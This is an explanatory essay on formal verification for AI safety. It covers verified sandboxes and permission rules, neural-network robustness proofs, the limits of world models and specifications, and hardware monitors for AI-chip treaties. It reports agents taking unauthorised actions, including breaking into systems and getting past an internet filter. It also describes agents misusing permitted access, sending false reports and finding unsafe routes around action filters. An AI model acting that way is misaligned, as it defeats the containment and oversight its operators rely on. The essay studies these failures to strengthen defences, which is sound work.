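Whether an organisation adopts verified software may depend on how well it fits with existing work. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees reported that engineering teams rejected tool-generated verified code because it "looks horrible". Verifying the code that people already use avoids this objection. Galois did this for parts of AWS-LibCrypto, Amazon's encryption library, so existing users of those parts got verified code without having to do anything. According to *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, the verified routines are identical to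 those in Google's BoringSSL. Microsoft has taken a similar approach with SymCrypt and is releasing verified code for two standard algorithms first.

AI should make it more common to verify existing software without changing it, because agents can handle awkward code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich usually adapted the proof to xv6's existing code, even where a small change to the code would have been easier.

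### Too few people who can judge a proof

Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world could do this work. If there are 400, and they work in pairs as fast as the xv6 team, which took 102 days, each pair could finish about 3.6 such systems a year. Together they would verify roughly 4.8 million lines a year. The Great Refactor alone proposes to translate 100 million lines. The second system should go faster than the first, since about a fifth of what the xv6 agents wrote isn't specific to xv6, but that wouldn't make up for the shortage of people.

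AI has already made one part of the expertise, fluency in a particular proof assistant, less important. When one of the two xv6 researchers switched the project from Rocq to Lean, the other barely noticed, because they discussed the proof with the agents at a level where the language didn't matter. A newcomer may no longer need months to learn a proof assistant's commands.

Judgement is harder to replace. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about the file system surviving a power cut was empty. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk after every restart, so it didn't cover files that a user had saved. Agents had recorded this in a design document, but the document contained so many minor details that the researchers hadn't read it in full. AI could explain the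 problem clearly once somebody asked the right question, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich were among the people most likely to ask it.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* therefore argues that charities should pay for people as well as computing. It proposes an international fellowship, an online course of two or three months for working programmers, and experts who would spend time inside companies and city governments. It warns that novices will have trouble telling useful proofs from worthless ones. Chlipala would rather see the money go to university research groups, which he thinks train more capable people than all the AI safety fellowships combined, though neither he nor the paper offers figures.

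### Buyers who can't tell the difference

A customer comparing two encryption products can see their prices and features but can't easily tell whether "formally verified" means a proof of full correctness or a proof that one function never reads outside an array.

The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose a good proof would save a buyer $50,000 in expected losses, but only one in ten products with the label has such a proof. If she can't tell which ones do, the label is worth about $5,000 to her. The company with the good proof can't charge enough to pay for the work, while the others spend very little and get the same $5,000. If the company with the good proof gives up, the label becomes worth even less. Cheap proofs may devalue the label further at first, as Keles warned.

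The evidence for this is indirect. Fifteen of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees had trouble explaining their results to non-experts, and six said it was hard to persuade people, especially in industry, that verification was worth it. But these are the sellers' impressions, and interviews with customers would be a better test. AI might also help buyers by reading a theorem and listing in plain words what the theorem leaves out. Nobody seems to have measured whether such lists change what people buy.

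Liability has a more direct effect on the developer's decision. In the earlier example, a flaw would do $10 million of damage and the developer pays for one fifth of it. A proof that cuts the chance of damage from 5% to 1% is worth

0.2 × (0.05 − 0.01) × $10 million = $80,000

to the developer, and $400,000 to everybody together. If the proof costs $100,000, the developer will refuse it even though society would gain $300,000. Cheaper proofs reduce the number of cases like this. Making developers pay for more of the damage reduces it as well, and would have done so before AI.

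### Where verification spread anyway

A few fields adopted verification while proofs were still expensive. Apple has used it in chip design for more than 15 years. Chip makers have a strong reason to verify their designs, since they can't patch a faulty circuit. Intel set aside $475 million to replace Pentium processors after a division error came to light in 1994.

Cloud companies use automatic proofs to check access policies, the rules about who may read or change a customer's data. A solver looks for a request that the policy would allow but the customer meant to forbid. Brugger and colleagues also cite a verified engine that makes access decisions at Amazon Web Services. In aviation, a supplement to the main software standard lets manufacturers count proofs in place of some tests, which can save them the cost of those tests.

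In each of these fields, somebody had already written the requirement down precisely, as an encryption standard, a processor manual, an access rule or a certification document. The requirement changes slowly, and whoever pays for the proof would also suffer from a failure. In cryptography, the cost is also spread over many devices, so even $10 million of work on corecrypto would come to less than half a cent per device.

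This comparison can't prove that these conditions are necessary. Much of the verified code was also small, so it may have been verified only because the proofs were feasible. If making proofs easier is enough, they should now start to appear for ordinary business software too. So far, the large projects of 2026 have covered encryption, an operating system, a messaging protocol and other software with a fairly clear purpose.

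### Laws and public money

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the main new law that changes these incentives. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected hardware and software have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and submit a fuller report within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*).

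The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are* says that manufacturers will have to design products securely, keep a risk assessment up to date, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

These duties don't require a proof, and a company that tests carefully and patches quickly can probably comply without one. But the Act makes each flaw more expensive for the manufacturer, which is like raising the share of the damage that it pays. If that share rose from one fifth to two fifths in the example above, the $100,000 proof would be worth $160,000 to the developer, so the developer should buy it. Nobody knows how much the Act will raise the share in practice, because no company has yet had to meet the main duties.

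The Act exempts medical devices, motor vehicles and aviation products, and it doesn't cover software that people use only through a browser. It also excludes free open-source software that nobody makes money from, which includes many of the libraries with the least money for security.

US agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA, have urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages, but the advice is voluntary and concerns the choice of language rather than proofs. Public funding, such as ARIA's programme and DARPA's TRACTOR, pays mainly for research and tools. An organisation that adopts the results still has to pay for upkeep for as long as it uses the software.

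## Verifying the software around an AI system and verifying the neural network itself

The proofs so far have concerned ordinary programs. An AI system contains ordinary programs too, but at its centre is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. When an AI agent does something in the outside world, the work passes through these parts in order:

user's request → inference server → neural network → proposed action → permission rules → sandbox → operating system → files, networks and people

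A log records what happens along the way. For each part, we can ask what a useful theorem would look like.

| Part | What it does | A possible theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Turns an input into an output, using its trained parameters (the weights) | Small changes to the input never change the answer |
| Inference server | Runs the network for many users | One user's text never reaches another user |
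| Permission rules | Decide which actions the agent may take | The agent can't email anyone outside the company |
| Sandbox | Limits the files and programs within the agent's reach | No program inside can change a file outside |
| Operating system | Runs the other programs and controls the hardware | No program can overwrite the operating system's own memory |
| Log | Records the agent's actions | Every action has an entry that nobody can delete |

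The neural network is the only part of an AI system produced by training. The rest, including Dalrymple's gatekeeper, is code of a kind that people already know how to verify.

### A theorem about every possible program

The xv6 proof already includes the operating-system theorem and a version of the sandbox theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no ordinary program, verified or not, can corrupt the xv6 kernel. The proof goes through a program's execution one processor step at a time:

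1. When the program starts, the memory it can reach doesn't overlap with any memory that the kernel uses.
2. At each step, the proof considers every instruction that the processor could possibly run.
3. Either the program keeps running and the two areas of memory remain separate, or the processor hands control to the kernel's own entry code, which has its own proof.

Since step 2 covers every instruction, the result holds even for a program that a very capable AI agent wrote to break in. While working through all the cases, the researchers were surprised to find that RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put a processor core to sleep. This does no harm, because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, but they had to extend their proof to allow for it.

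An attacker could also try a malformed program file. If loading the file required enough memory to reach the top of the address range, xv6 would run into a page it reserves for itself and crash. The proof shows that this can't happen, because the kernel would first have to allocate more memory than the machine has.

The sandbox blocks six requests that a program can make to the kernel: opening a file, creating or removing a link to one, making a directory, making a device file, and killing another process. The same limits apply to any program that the sandboxed program starts. The theorem guarantees that the sandboxed program can't change any file, unless the program that launched it passed it an open file.

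The sandboxed program can still print to the console, and it could imitate the system's prompt to fool the user. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore guarantee nothing about what appears on the console from that point until the machine restarts. Their guarantees also still don't cover data leaks between programs.

The machine in the xv6 model has processor cores, memory, serial ports and a disk, but no network card or graphics processor. AI agents usually need a network connection, and large neural networks run on graphics processors or similar chips. Somebody would have to model those devices and verify the code that controls them before the same theorem could cover a sandbox for a working AI system.

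### Rules about what an agent may do

An operating system can stop a program from opening a file, but it has no rules for which customers an agent may email. Companies write such rules in a policy language. *Cedar* (2024) introduced one of the best-studied, also called Cedar, whose designers include Amazon Web Services staff. An application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which allows or denies it.

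As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule either permits or forbids an action, names who may do what to which resource, and can add conditions. A company might give its email agent two rules:

- permit (agent, send, message) when the recipient is an employee
- forbid (agent, send, message) when the message has a customer file attached

Cedar allows a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The agent can therefore send a plain message to a colleague. It can't send a colleague a customer file, because the second rule forbids that, and it can't write to an outsider, because no rule permits it.

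Cedar's designers limited the language so that a solver can reason about every possible request. To check the rules above, the company could ask it to prove:

for every request r, if the rules allow r, then r's recipient is an employee

A solver can also compare two versions of the rules and confirm that a rewrite leaves everybody's permissions the same.

All this relies on the engine applying the rules correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that it has the right properties. They then wrote the real engine in Rust and tested it against the model on randomly generated requests. The proofs cover only the model, so a rare fault in the Rust code could still let a forbidden request through.

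The developers said they did not ship the Lean version itself because few programmers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and a bug in its compiler could cause a security hole. An AI agent later found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, which suggests that the last worry was reasonable.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) offers a way to close the gap by generating the enforcement code from the specification, with a proof that the two agree. The tradeoff is a language that can't express everything Cedar can.

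Even if the engine and its rules have no errors, the agent can still misuse whatever the rules allow. The email agent could send a colleague a false report, and every theorem about the system would still hold. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If one rule lets the agent read customer records and another lets it post on the company's website, it can publish the records. A further rule could forbid posting once the agent has read a customer record, but the application would have to track what the agent had read and report it correctly to the engine.

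### Proving that a small change keeps the answer

For the network itself, the property that researchers study most is local robustness. Suppose a network sorts images into classes, and x is one image, written as a list of pixel values. The network is robust at x within distance ε if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, class(x′) = class(x)

The theorem means that altering each pixel by ε or less can't change the network's answer. It doesn't require the answer to be right, so it can hold even for a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

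Testing can't cover all the altered images, so verifiers calculate limits on what the network can output. This is called bound propagation. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, a + b)
- h₂ = max(0, a − b)
- score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network answers "yes" if the score is above zero. At a = 2 and b = 1, the neurons give 3 and 1 and the score is 1.5, so the answer is "yes". To check whether the answer can change within ε = 0.5, we consider every a from 1.5 to 2.5 and every b from 0.5 to 1.5.

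The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron. The first neuron lies between 2 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so the score is at least 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5. This bound is too pessimistic to settle the question because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which needs a = 1.5, with the highest value of h₂, which needs a = 2.5.

A better method keeps the formulas instead of just the ranges. Neither a + b nor a − b is ever negative here, so

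score = (a + b) − (a − b) − 0.5 = 2b − 0.5

Since b is at least 0.5, the score is at least 0.5, and the answer is always yes.

With ε = 0.7, a − b can be negative, so the formula for h₂ changes partway through the range. The verifier splits the problem into two cases:

- If a − b is zero or more, the score is 2b − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.
- If a − b is negative, h₂ is 0 and the score is a + b − 0.5, which is at least 1.1.

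The answer is still always yes. At ε = 0.8 it is not always yes, because a = 2 and b = 0.2 give a score of −0.1.

Splitting into cases like this is called branch and bound. A network with 40 neurons like h₂ could need up to 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion. Good verifiers avoid most of them by finding bounds tight enough to settle many cases at once, but the worst case is why large networks are hard to verify.

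### What the 2026 competition covered

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools in this annual comparison of verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the best tools the year before, it uses bound propagation with branch and bound.

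Verifying small networks has become much faster. One set of 186 problems concerns 45 networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems allowed changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another set includes networks of up to 68 million parameters that generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the best tools solved 20 of those 21 problems. These networks have only five inputs, so their input can vary in far fewer directions.

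Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are at the other end of the scale. The competition's transformer problems use two image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The problems allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

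Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition that was trained this way classified 57.2% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 for only 35.5% of all test images.

The verifiers can also be wrong. The judges marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

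AI is also helping to build verification tools. Two researchers used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems but didn't beat the best existing tool overall. Tools like this should reduce the resources needed to verify networks that existing tools can already handle, but they may not work on much larger ones.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

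Bound propagation doesn't require understanding why a network gives its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use such an understanding, drawn from research into how a network computes its answers (mechanistic interpretability). They looked for proofs that small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list are right at least a certain share of the time.

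The crude proof runs the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs for lists of four and about 10¹⁸ for lists of ten. A shorter proof might use the fact that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Checking that the larger number of any pair gets more attention could take as few as 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons.

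Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the researchers' explanation is good, the bound is close to the true accuracy and the proof is short. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network shortens proofs, although they couldn't do much to shorten the part about how the network copies the number.

The main obstacle was the small effects that no explanation covers. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change the network's score by up to 0.1. A proof has to assume they might all push in the same direction, for a total of 10. If they are independent and random, the total will usually be around 1. A network whose explained terms favor the right number by 5 will then almost always be right, but the proof can't establish this. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

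Their networks had a single layer and lacked some components of ordinary language models. Later work has used the method mostly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats a tight bound and a short proof as signs that an explanation is accurate and simple. It also cites follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). This approach could make interpretability research more rigorous, but it is far from providing a guarantee about a chatbot's behavior.

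### Why this doesn't reach language models

Size is one reason. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be about 700 times as large as VGGNet-16 and more than a million times as large as the competition's small transformers. Each token the model writes also becomes part of its next input, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen posted *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

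A much faster verifier would still need a property to prove. For images, it is reasonable to require that the class stay the same when the brightness changes slightly. But small changes in wording can matter a great deal. "Which cleaning products should I mix?" and "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" differ by one word and need very different answers. Conversely, two requests for the same dangerous recipe may have no words in common.

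One set of problems in the competition shows how far researchers have got in verifying networks that classify text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the points these lists represent, and used verifiers to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same answer. But a new rewording may land outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

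For a chatbot, we would want something like

for every prompt p, Harmful(p, answer(p)) = false

Nobody has a formal definition of Harmful that captures what people mean by the word. Developers could train another network to classify answers as harmful or harmless and use its output as the definition. The theorem would then guarantee only that the classifier labels every answer harmless, including any harmful ones that it misclassifies.

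### Which failures a proof would have stopped

In 2026 AI companies reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' systems. Whether verified software would have helped depends on the cause. In some cases the company had misconfigured a test, and in another an agent got past a filter meant to limit its internet access.

Proving a theorem like xv6's about the sandbox and the operating system would prevent an agent from exploiting bugs in them. This is the clearest case for verification, and it becomes stronger as agents get better at finding bugs.

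When misconfiguration causes a failure, the software may have done exactly what its settings required. Suppose an engineer connects a test network to the internet by mistake. A proof that the operating system works correctly wouldn't catch the error, but a check of the settings might. A solver could try to prove that no machine in the test can reach an outside address, and fail because of the bad connection. Someone would have to think to run this check, and the solver's description of the network would have to match the real cables and settings.

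The internet filter is a harder case. The agent could find a route around the filter even if the filter provably blocks every forbidden address. A useful theorem would cover the whole boundary, including every route by which data can leave.

If the agent misuses access it legitimately has, proofs about the software don't help. The remedy is to give the agent less access or have a person approve certain actions. Verified software then ensures that the agent can't get around these limits.

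### How much the surroundings can do

Supporters of verifying the software around a model argue, with good reason, that we can't yet prove anything important about a large language model, but we can prove that a sandbox will contain it whatever it does. The proof still holds when the next model is better at hacking, and, as with the water tank, it doesn't depend on the model being aligned.

Critics answer that an agent is useful because of what it is allowed to do. An agent that manages a company's email, payments and code could ruin the company using only the permissions it was given. A tighter sandbox would reduce the danger but also make the agent less useful. Even a model that can only write text can deceive the person who reads it, much as the xv6 program can print a false prompt.

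Both sides are right about different jobs. An agent that proves theorems needs no internet connection, only a statement to prove and somewhere to write its answer, and a proof checker can examine everything it produces. Verifying the software around it would remove most of the risk. For the agent that manages email and payments, the same verification would remove the risk of a break-in but leave the larger danger of bad decisions that the rules allow. Companies can reduce that danger by splitting the job among several agents with fewer permissions each, so that the one that reads customer records can't also post on the website.

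## Whether world models and safety specifications keep pace with provers

Dalrymple's gatekeeper is meant to stop the bad decisions that permission rules allow. Provers have improved greatly since 2024, but the gatekeeper will be useful only if its world model and safety specification also become good enough.

### How quickly each component gets feedback

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade each attempt immediately, as a kernel does for proofs. A computer can only partly grade a specification. It can look for contradictions and check that the specification accepts known good outcomes and rejects known bad ones, but it can't detect a requirement that nobody mentioned. For example, the water tank's specification is that the level never exceeds 100 centimetres. If the fire brigade also relies on the tank, a controller that keeps it empty meets the specification but leaves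 the town with no water to fight fires.

Only observation can show whether a world model is accurate, and this can take years. In the tank example, a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error per minute added 1% a week to the risk. Suppose the engineers want to confirm that figure by watching the tank. If the error rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no errors in N minutes would be

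(1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

This falls below 5% when N is about 3 million, so the engineers would need nearly six years without an error to be reasonably sure that the true rate is no higher. A better prover wouldn't shorten that time, but watching a hundred tanks at once would cut it to three weeks, provided the tanks and their surroundings are alike.

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) describes the same pattern across AI. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have excelled in games, mathematics and coding, where attempts take few resources, but have not had the same success with robots or scientific experiments. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for robotics. One system that writes training environments for robots costs about $15 in model fees per run, but testing what it writes takes about 24 hours on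 eight graphics processors. Automatic judges are cheaper but less reliable. On one benchmark, the best of thirteen AI judges scored 0.77 at telling whether a robot had completed its task, where guessing would score 0.5.

### An event that the model leaves out

Suppose a factory next to the water tank sometimes empties its own tank into it, and nobody told the designers. This happens with a chance of one in a thousand each minute, or about once every 17 hours, and makes the tank overflow. Over 10,000 minutes, about a week, the chance of at least one overflow is

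1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The proof is still valid, and according to the model, the verifier was right to approve every action. A prover that lowered the proved risk from one in a million to one in a billion per minute would make almost no difference.

A monitor can help by detecting when the water rises faster than the model allows. If it triggers the backup in time on 99% of these occasions, the weekly risk falls to about 10%. Reducing the risk to 1% would require 99.9%. The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. Suppose rain raises the water by 3 centimetres a minute, but a faulty gauge's reading falls a further 2 centimetres below the true level each minute. The readings then rise by only 1 centimetre a minute, which is within the model's range, so the monitor doesn't trigger the backup as the tank fills.

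A capable AI system may also run into the model's mistakes more often than chance would suggest, because it looks for unusual actions that work well. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a related problem with a language model that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments without running them. If such a model learns only from successful runs, it is least accurate on faulty programs, where a search most needs good predictions. The training data therefore included failed runs. Grid operators can't cause blackouts to collect such data, but they can simulate them.

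### Dickson's criticisms and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the fullest case that world models won't be good enough soon. It begins with the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

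He expects proofs about physical systems to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. His main comparison is with self-driving cars. Their makers have spent heavily on safety and formally verify parts of the software, but they don't guarantee that the cars won't crash.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that a guarantee is only about a model, but says the model can be accurate without being exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. It may also include things that couldn't. The tank's range of 0 to 5 centimetres of rain works this way. Dickson had also objected that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. Under Ammann's approach, if engineers know only that the level is between 60 and 70, they can assume 70. She also denies promising perfect safety, and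 says a proved upper limit on the probability of harm is enough.

This is a good answer in principle, but a cautious model can make a system useless. A car's braking distance, ignoring reaction time, is

v² ÷ 2a

where v is its speed and a is how quickly it can slow down. At 20 metres a second, it needs 25 metres on a dry road (a = 8), 50 metres on a wet one (a = 4) and 200 metres on ice (a = 1). If the model can't rule out ice, the car has to leave a 200-metre gap all year round. A temperature sensor would help, but then the guarantee depends on the sensor.

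In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and the whole agenda "vaporware", and he asked for a demonstration. He added that a monitor would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This last criticism is weaker, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition still holds.

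#### Biology and society

Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that the question can be much narrower. To show that a virus won't infect people, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 5,000 relevant surface proteins, they would have 150,000 pairs to check. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

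Her version is a far smaller task than simulating a body, but each of the 150,000 answers would need a reliable limit on its error. She concedes that the full plan is too hard for current methods. It also covers only infection, and Dickson points out that DNA can do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it directly into a human cell.

Omohundro, commenting on the same reply, proposes a safeguard whose proof involves no biology. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and synthesis machines would provably make nothing else. This would stop a new virus as well as a known one, unless the board approved it by mistake. But researchers constantly need new sequences, so the board would have to judge each one without a proof that it is safe.

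Misinformation is harder still. A chatbot's developers can't know whether someone will paste its answer into an email or a political speech, so Dickson asks whose mind they would have to model. Ammann says her approach isn't suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and she doesn't claim to have a solution.

#### Help from AI

Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs, but says the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. Because experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, he doubts that human-level AI would change much soon. He also says that by the time superintelligent AI could help, it would be too late.

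Ammann expects AI to help sooner, as an assistant to human modellers. As in Dalrymple's plan, people would still review the model.

Dickson and Ammann disagree less than it seems. Dickson is right about biology and conversation, since Ammann offers no near-term guarantee for either. Still, an incomplete model can support a useful proof about an engineered system, as Ammann argues. She lists electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates, but gives no measurements showing that models of them are good enough.

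ARIA has since turned to cybersecurity, which brings its plans closer to Dickson's position. Ammann's 2026 thesis suggests checking models of climate, epidemics and the economy for consistency instead of proving them correct. Its main example of past success, like the Mars proof, is a result about software. In a DARPA programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

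### What AI can already write

Some evidence now bears on Ammann's prediction. *Code World Model* (2026) describes WorldCoder, a system she had cited, in which an AI agent writes a Python program that predicts what will happen in an environment. The agent then acts in the environment and corrects the program. People can read and test this program, which they can't easily do with a neural network.

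Better language models may help only up to a point. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compared several language models at writing world models as programs for two small simulated environments. The weaker ones earned almost no reward. Performance jumped once a language model could work out the main rules, then largely levelled off. It may have levelled off because the environments were simple, so stronger language models could still help with real systems.

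Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, tackles the cost of experiments directly. A language model proposes several explanations of the data, and the system works out how probable each one is and picks the next experiment by how much it should help. For example, two laws for the speed of a chemical reaction might be

rate = C and rate = C ÷ (1 + C)

where C is the concentration. At C = 0.01 they differ by about 1%, so a noisy measurement may not separate them. At C = 10 one predicts a rate 11 times higher than the other, and a single measurement settles the matter. Murphy's system needed less data than the alternatives on problems that included chemical reactions, blood sugar and a simulated neuron.

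This is the best reason to think Dickson was too pessimistic about AI's help with modelling. But the savings apply to experiments that scientists can safely run, and good predictions don't guarantee a limit on a model's errors.

Progress on specifications looks slower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on making AI agents' plans safe. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a translation with the wrong meaning can still pass every grammar check. Robotics has a similar problem: Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot tasks, about a quarter of which involved a success test that contradicted the instructions or checked for something the instructions didn't mention.

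Rules about single actions can also fail to keep a whole task safe. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a filter blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling transactions. But in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their review's main conclusions their lowest certainty rating.

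### What the systems sold as "world models" can do

Companies also use the term "world model" for AI systems that generate video of what might happen next. These systems learn from recordings and don't contain the explicit rules that a verifier needs. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested whether generated videos obey physical laws in mechanics, fluids, heat and other areas, and the best of eight systems scored 57.76 out of 100. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), found that larger models tend to produce better-looking and more consistent videos but still break physical laws.

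Other AI systems can't yet reliably judge whether the videos obey the laws of physics. In *Principia* (2026), the best video-interpreting model was 67% accurate, and most did little better than guessing.

More accurate prediction would solve only part of the problem. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how the risk changes when visibility worsens during a journey. A safety argument needs that causal link, the model's assumptions, and bounds on its errors. Today's systems usually leave these out.

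Learned models could still become useful to a verifier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents, as a research direction, learning simplified models with a measurable error that a proof could take into account. Low scores for video generators are also not evidence against the equations that engineers already use for power lines or aircraft.

### Where guarantees look feasible first

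| Domain | What engineers can model well | What the model may miss | Prospects for a useful guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and software | Logic and instructions | Timing, heat, physical attacks | Available now for selected parts |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Flight paths over the next minute or so | Faulty sensors, pilots who ignore advice | Good for narrow manoeuvres |
| Power grids | Electrical flows and total demand | Attacks, equipment that fails together | Good for limited control decisions |
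| Self-driving cars | Braking and steering | Hidden pedestrians, other drivers | Partial, often at the cost of speed |
| New DNA sequences | Matches against a list | Effects on the body | Limited to what the list allows |
| Open-ended assistants | Permissions and message routes | What people will do with an answer | Poor for the content of answers |

Chip design comes first because engineers build the physical object to fit the model. Manufacturers follow design rules that keep each circuit's behaviour close to simple logic, so a proof about the logic largely applies to the chip. Software benefits in the same way because it runs on these chips. ARIA also moved towards software partly because feedback there is faster, so engineers can find and fix a bad assumption sooner.

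Aircraft are harder, although the space around them is fairly empty and their movements are predictable over short periods. Verifiers can now handle small collision-avoidance networks, so part of the proof is practical. But those results concern the advice the networks give. Proving that two aircraft stay apart also requires a model of how quickly pilots respond.

When a power grid has many customers, its operator can predict total demand without predicting what each home will do. Suppose a million homes each have a heater that draws 1 kilowatt and is on half the time, independently of the others. Average demand is 500 megawatts, and the typical variation around it is only 0.5 megawatts. But an attacker who switched on 100,000 idle heaters together would add 100 megawatts, 200 times the typical variation. Under a model that treats the homes as independent, this would be practically impossible.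 The designers could include such an attack in the model, but they would have to think of it and keep enough spare power to survive it.

Open-ended assistants come last because nobody can list all the effects of a conversation. Ammann suggests a way to limit hidden messages when a task has an exact answer. The AI system must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is possible, so it can only choose whether to give the answer or decline. One reader of her reply asked how much economically valuable work could meet that condition. Much of what people ask an assistant to do, such as drafting a letter or giving advice, has many acceptable answers.

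## Verified components for governing AI chips and checking treaties

Dalrymple's original plan depended on governments agreeing to run the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. Each government would want evidence that its rivals were keeping the agreement, but none would let foreign inspectors copy its models. AI chips may offer a way to check or enforce the agreement without revealing the models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A chip, or a device attached to it, could record the chip's computations or block any that break an agreed rule.

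A government has little reason to trust a monitoring device that its rival designed. It might accept a proof about the device, because it can recheck the proof on its own computers.

### A processor that monitors the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025), a study commissioned by ARIA, describes a design of this kind. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The design is flexible because the parties can change the rules after the chips are installed.

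Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model that hasn't passed a safety test. The system could work like this:

1. The AI chip receives a piece of training work.
2. The guarantee processor adds the operations to a running total for that model.
3. If the total is within the limit, the work goes ahead, and the guarantee processor signs a record of it with a secret key.
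4. If the total would exceed the limit, the guarantee processor blocks the work until it receives a signed certificate that the model passed the test.

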